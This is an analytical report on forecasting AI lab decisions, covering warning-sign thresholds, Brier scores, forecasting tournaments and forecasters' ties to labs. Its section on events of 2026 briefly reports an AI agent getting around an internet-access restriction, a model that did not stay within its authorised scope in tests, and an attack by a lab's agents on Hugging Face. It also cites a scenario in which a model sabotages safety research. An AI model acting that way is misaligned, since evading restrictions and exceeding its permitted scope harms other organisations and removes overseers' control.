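Scenario probabilities go out of date, so the panel needs to decide in advance what would make it reconsider them. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for triggers such as the automation of AI research and an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. But they warn against responding automatically when such a trigger occurs. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

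These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires a review and perhaps a small, reversible step, but leaves the large decision to people who know the circumstances. Each warning sign then needs a threshold, a source, a planned response and an owner, who is a named person who checks the source and must report when the threshold is crossed. Without an owner, everyone may notice the sign and assume someone else is dealing with it.

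The software firm might use these three.

| | Research automation | Staff | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The lab's newest model completes half of a set of two-week software projects unaided, and the lab's last two major releases were less than four months apart | Three of ten listed safety and security leaders leave within a year | A bill to ban unlicensed releases of frontier models passes one chamber of the legislature |
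| Source | An outside evaluator's report; the lab's release notes | A list fixed at the start, checked against public profiles | The legislature's official record |
| Owner | Head of engineering | Manager of the supplier contract | The firm's lawyer |
| Planned response | Ask the panel for new scenario probabilities within two weeks; test a second supplier's model | Ask the lab who now approves releases; repeat the firm's own security checks | Ask the lab which models would need a licence; negotiate a right to leave the contract |
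| Likely false alarm | The evaluator's projects are easier than real ones | A share offering lets staff sell their shares and leave | The other chamber rejects the bill |

The research sign has two parts because a lab may need more automation just to keep up its present pace, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Completed projects show what the AI can do, while the gap between releases is a crude measure of whether the lab has sped up. The regulation sign covers only one route to regulation and would probably have missed the American government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so the lawyer should also watch for executive orders.

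The staff threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suppose that each of the ten leaders has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a normal year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three leave is 18 per cent. If something goes wrong at the lab and the rate doubles to 30 per cent, that chance rises to 62 per cent. A threshold of four would cut false alarms to 5 per cent a year, but it would catch only 35 per cent of the bad years. Since the planned response is a few questions and a security check, the firm can accept more false alarms and use the lower threshold. If the response were cancelling the contract, the firm should use the higher one or wait for a second sign. People also tend to leave in groups, so the chance of at least three departures in a harmless year is probably higher than 18 per cent.

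A sign must also appear early enough to act on. If the firm needs six months to change suppliers, a sign that comes two months before a licensing law takes effect is too late. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which can wait for actual job losses before paying out more unemployment insurance but need years beforehand to set up the programme. They also think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The firm's owners could check their sources every month, which would take perhaps an hour for these three signs.

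When a sign appears, the panel can use its earlier numbers to estimate how far to change the forecast. Suppose it had put the chance of the research sign appearing by the end of 2027 at 70 per cent if progress is fast, 20 if it is steady and 5 if it is slow. With scenario probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the overall chance of the sign is

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.32.

If the sign appears, the chance of fast progress rises from 30 per cent to 0.21/0.32, or about 66 per cent. The chance of steady progress falls to 31 per cent and that of slow progress to 3 per cent. If the sign affects the licensing forecast only by changing the probabilities of the scenarios, the chance of a licensing law rises from 35 to 49 per cent. A sign that was equally likely in all three scenarios would leave all these probabilities unchanged.

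If the sign has not appeared by the end of 2027, the chance of fast progress falls to 13 per cent and the chance of licensing to 28 per cent. The head of engineering should report that too, because the firm may be paying for preparations it no longer needs.

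## Scoring the forecasts and finding their biases

Judging a panel requires scoring many of its forecasts and comparing the result with what a forecaster who made no effort would have scored. A single outcome isn't enough, because it can only contradict a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. If a panel gives a licensing law a 35 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2029, finding out whether the law exists then won't show whether 35 per cent was a good forecast.

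The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A panelist who gave an event a 20 per cent chance scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if it happens, and 0.2², or 0.04, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

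The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the one used for LEAP's prizes, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. If a panelist thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance and reports 20 per cent, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. It rises to 0.18 if the panelist says 5 per cent to sound decisive, and to 0.20 if they say 40 per cent to be safe.

Few readers have a feel for Brier scores, so the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a "Brier Index" in March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes it as a scale on which always guessing 50 per cent scores 50 per cent and perfect foresight scores 100 per cent. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

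### Calibration and simple baselines

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible events at AI labs happen. One forecaster gives every event a 20 per cent chance, which is calibrated and earns a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Another gives 25 of the events a 60 per cent chance, and 15 of them happen, and gives the other 75 about a 7 per cent chance, and five happen. The second forecaster is also calibrated but scores 0.11, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

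Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be biased on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

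A panel's score is more informative when compared with the score of a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Such baselines are hard to beat when events are rare. Suppose a panel gives a 10 per cent chance on each of ten questions about whether a lab will dismiss its chief executive, while the no-change baseline gives zero. If no lab does, the panel scores 0.01 and the baseline a perfect 0. If one does, the panel scores 0.09 and the baseline 0.10. Because a single dismissal changes which one scores better, ten questions are far too few to show which is the better forecaster.

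### The 2022 tournament on AI benchmarks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. Four AI questions were among the worst misses. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

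| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than guessing 50 per cent. The scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because a forecaster who spreads 100 per cent over several possible results can't put much on any one of them. All four errors also probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected, which makes them closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

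The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may reflect optimism about the technology they work on rather than better understanding. Such optimism helps when a technology advances quickly. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

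Individual participants didn't beat the no-change baseline or the trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it didn't beat the trend. An organiser who publishes a panel's forecast should therefore put the trend beside it, so readers can see whether the panel added anything.

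### Training budgets, and a disagreement that lasted

One tournament question, which came close to measuring a lab's internal conditions, asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI training run. For the end of 2024, the median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $60 million. Hadshar compared these answers with the inputs to a model by Epoch AI, which already put the largest reasonable run at $60 million in 2023. On Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, the answer for the earliest year was 178, apparently in millions of dollars, while the median forecast from the site's users was 127.7. The two questions may not cover the same year, but a run of that cost would be about five times what the superforecasters expected for 2024 and three times what the experts expected.

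Both groups were also cautious about growth in spending. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6 to 11 per cent a year, and the experts' answers imply 6 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI, extrapolating past trends, used 34 to 91 per cent. Spending takes nearly seven years to double at 11 per cent a year, and about two and a half at 34 per cent. The experts' initial forecasts for 2030 were well above the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after discussion, which now looks like a move in the wrong direction.

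The participants' written reasons show that they were guessing how managers would act as well as how the technology would develop. Some thought that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting back, or that a shortage of training text would keep models small. "Maybe the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off," one team wrote. Those who forecast higher costs pointed to competition between wealthy companies. A panel of people who had set research budgets might have given that argument more weight, though nobody has tested this.

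The tournament gave participants four months to persuade one another, and rewarded reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Afterwards they still disagreed about transformative AI, which the organisers defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 per cent. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070, and the median expert 16 per cent. When Hadshar put the two groups' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's model, it gave 53 and 65 per cent respectively. Either the participants didn't believe such models, or they had never connected their short-term forecasts with their long-term ones.

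The forecasters' record so far doesn't show which side is right about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks, so the people who were right about 2024 are no more likely to be on one side than the other. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both very bad scores.

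### LEAP on coding and on long tasks

LEAP's panelists made the same kind of mistake three years later. In the survey of late 2025, they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, five years earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

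This is a fair judgement of the forecast, but the score is weaker evidence about the model. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three in total. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. That is unlikely, but it becomes more likely when several labs submit models and only the best score counts.

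In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time on software work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' median would be too low if the record rose by more than 18 minutes in the remaining seven months.

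Extrapolating the past trend would have produced almost the same forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly seven months for such horizons since 2019. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, that gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, while doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. So the panel mainly had to decide whether the old trend still held, and its median suggests it thought so. One jump doesn't prove that the trend has changed. An organiser could ask panelists for their expected doubling time to learn what they are assuming.

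### Does an error on technology carry over?

Panels do not seem to be too cautious about AI in general, so their forecasts about labs should not all be raised. The best evidence for this is the 2025 survey of 421 people that Epoch AI helped to analyse, because the same people forecast technology, money and public opinion for the same year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
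| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technological advancement the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, but it predicted half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Adjusting both of those forecasts upward to correct the revenue error would have made the public concern forecast worse. The respondents were also mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress, so other panels may make different errors.

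Respondents misjudged how AI systems would score on Cybench, a hacking test, probably because they misjudged the labs. Many thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because such scores would attract scrutiny, but companies were less reluctant than they expected.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave a 60 per cent chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65 per cent for the same change in model autonomy, and 30 per cent that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, averaging 0.26, about the same as guessing 50 per cent on every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Three questions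 are very few, but they suggest that someone who is good at forecasting benchmarks may do no better than chance at forecasting what a lab will declare.

Errors about technology carry over when a panel builds one forecast on another. In the licensing example, doubling the chance of fast progress raised the chance of a law from 35 to 46 per cent. But the panel may also be wrong about how governments would respond to fast progress, and that error could be larger and in the opposite direction.

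Forecasts about staff have no comparable record. A panel could start one by asking the same members to forecast both benchmark results and staff departures, then checking whether members who were more accurate on one were also more accurate on the other. With 15 members, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Three events of 2026

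Labs and governments made several decisions in 2026 that can be checked against earlier forecasts. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next day, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

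None of the panels, scenarios and games described so far includes any of the three as an event with a probability and a deadline, though some came close.

| Event | Closest earlier forecast | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading lab stops using a model that sabotages safety research | The story sets this in late 2027, after a leak, with officials on the deciding committee |
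| Shelved release | In LEAP's ninth survey, some panelists expected labs to hold back dangerous models themselves | This was a reason given for a forecast about government bans, and had no probability of its own |
| Voluntary accord | In the European Delphi study, only about 13 per cent thought severe restrictions on larger models likely | The low figure fits a voluntary accord, but would fit no accord at all equally well |

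Some misses were clearer. In the Intelligence Rising games, no team that was ready to deploy waited because of safety concerns, so anyone using the games as a guide would have expected OpenAI to release its model. The Centre for Future Generations considered using a lab that crosses its own safety threshold as a scenario driver, but dropped the idea. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise, but not what OpenAI would do when they did.

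*AI 2027* also has officials join the leading lab's management and share its decisions. The accord gives companies an outside auditor and a board committee, which is much less state control than *AI 2027* predicted, though the scenario's date for officials joining management is still a year away.

The three events are not independent tests. All of them came within three months of a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A panel that had foreseen the attack might have foreseen much of the rest. LEAP's question about AI accidents would not have counted the attack, because it required 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An incident well below such a threshold can still change a lab's conduct.

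Other forecasters may have done better, since public platforms carry thousands of questions and one of them may have covered a pause or a withheld release. A panel could have asked in January 2026: "Will OpenAI state publicly by 31 December that it has paused training of its most capable models for at least seven days on safety or security grounds?" The question's writer would have had to decide whether stopping one kind of training counts, since the August pause covered only reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. If the question resolved yes, a panel that answered 5 per cent would have scored 0.90, and one that answered 30 per cent would have scored 0.49.

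### Matching without hindsight

A reader who already knows what happened can find a match in almost any long scenario. *AI 2027* has two endings that begin with opposite decisions about a dangerous model, so a reader could call one of them correct whichever decision a real lab made. Longer scenarios also offer more chances for a match. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has a 20 per cent chance of resembling some real event, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent.

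For a fairer check, the organiser lists the scenario's claims and their dates before the events, and writes down how similar an event must be to count as a match. Later, judges compare the list with a mix of real events and equally plausible invented ones, such as a merger between two labs or a licensing law passed by Congress. The judges should have had no part in writing the scenario and should not have followed the news closely. If they find matches for two of three real events and four of six invented ones, the match rate is the same for both, so the matches aren't evidence of foresight.

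The organiser also needs a rule for choosing events. All three events above involve restraint by companies or governments, and a reader who picked the year's fastest advances instead would judge the same forecasts differently. The organiser could use each month's most widely reported story about a lab, whatever its subject.

### Forecasters who depend on the labs

Many of the people who can forecast what a lab will do work for a lab, hope to, or rely on its models and data. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the labs. They point out that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, averaging more of their forecasts won't help much.

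Excluding everyone with ties to a lab would remove most of the people who know how it works. Some evidence suggests the ties do less harm than one might fear. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's industry members and its economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. Most of the panel rejected the lab leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. But these questions were about AI in general, and an engineer who forecasts electricity use without bias may still be too hopeful about whether their employer will keep a promise.

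An organiser can measure that bias by asking the same employees about their own lab and its rivals. Suppose they give their own labs' promises an 80 per cent chance of being kept and rivals' promises 60 per cent, and the labs keep 60 per cent of both. The employees overestimate their own labs by 20 percentage points, which the organiser can subtract from their later forecasts. Measuring the bias takes dozens of resolved questions, which a panel would need several years to collect.

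The source used to settle a question can also depend on a lab. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Even an independent forecaster could have lost points because of a result that OpenAI was in a position to influence. On LEAP, the panelists themselves will decide some questions, such as whether AGI exists, and those who forecast an early date may be inclined to decide that it has arrived. With hundreds of voters, no individual can gain much by voting this way, but a bias that most of them share would go unnoticed.

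Replacing people with AI forecasters wouldn't end this dependence, since AI forecasters run on language models that the labs make. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. According to the Hindustan Times, some of the best systems combine models from different firms, which should reduce any bias a model has towards its maker. Combining models won't remove an error they all share, such as giving too much weight to what labs publish about themselves. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help either, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the ten best did.

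### Forecasts that change the outcome

A useful warning may score badly as a forecast. Suppose a panel gives a 40 per cent chance that a lab's agents will break into another company's systems within a year. The lab reads this and tightens its controls, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If no break-in happens, the panel scores 0.16, while a careless panel that said 10 per cent from the start gets a better score of 0.01.

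Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. If a respected panel says that a lab will probably run out of money, its investors may leave and its best researchers may look for other jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent, and that a popular story about AI may provoke regulation nobody had planned. They add that a shared forecast can help companies and governments prepare for the same date.

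Most panels are too obscure for their forecasts to influence what labs do. *AI 2027* is better known, and lab researchers and congressional staff have played the game based on it. There is no evidence that the scenario influenced OpenAI's pauses. But if a lab's leaders have read a story in which stopping a suspect model leads to the better ending, and they later stop one, an observer can't easily tell whether the writers predicted the decision or suggested it.

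One remedy is to ask for two forecasts, such as the chance of a break-in if the lab tightens its controls and the chance if it doesn't. The organiser scores only the forecast whose condition is met, so the panel's score no longer suffers when a lab heeds its warning. But a panelist who wants to frighten the lab can exaggerate the unscored forecast without hurting their score. Comparing labs that tighten their controls with labs that don't may not show the effect of the controls, because the labs that tighten them may have been more careful, or in more danger, to begin with. Astral Codex Ten describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw.

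The organiser can also seal some forecasts by depositing them with a third party until the questions resolve. Suppose a panel answers 40 questions about labs with an average probability of 30 per cent, then publishes a random half and seals the rest. It should expect six events in each half. If six happen among the sealed questions and only two among the published ones, the published forecasts may have prompted labs to prevent some of the events, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Nobody can act on the sealed forecasts, so they should not cover any danger that the lab could still prevent.
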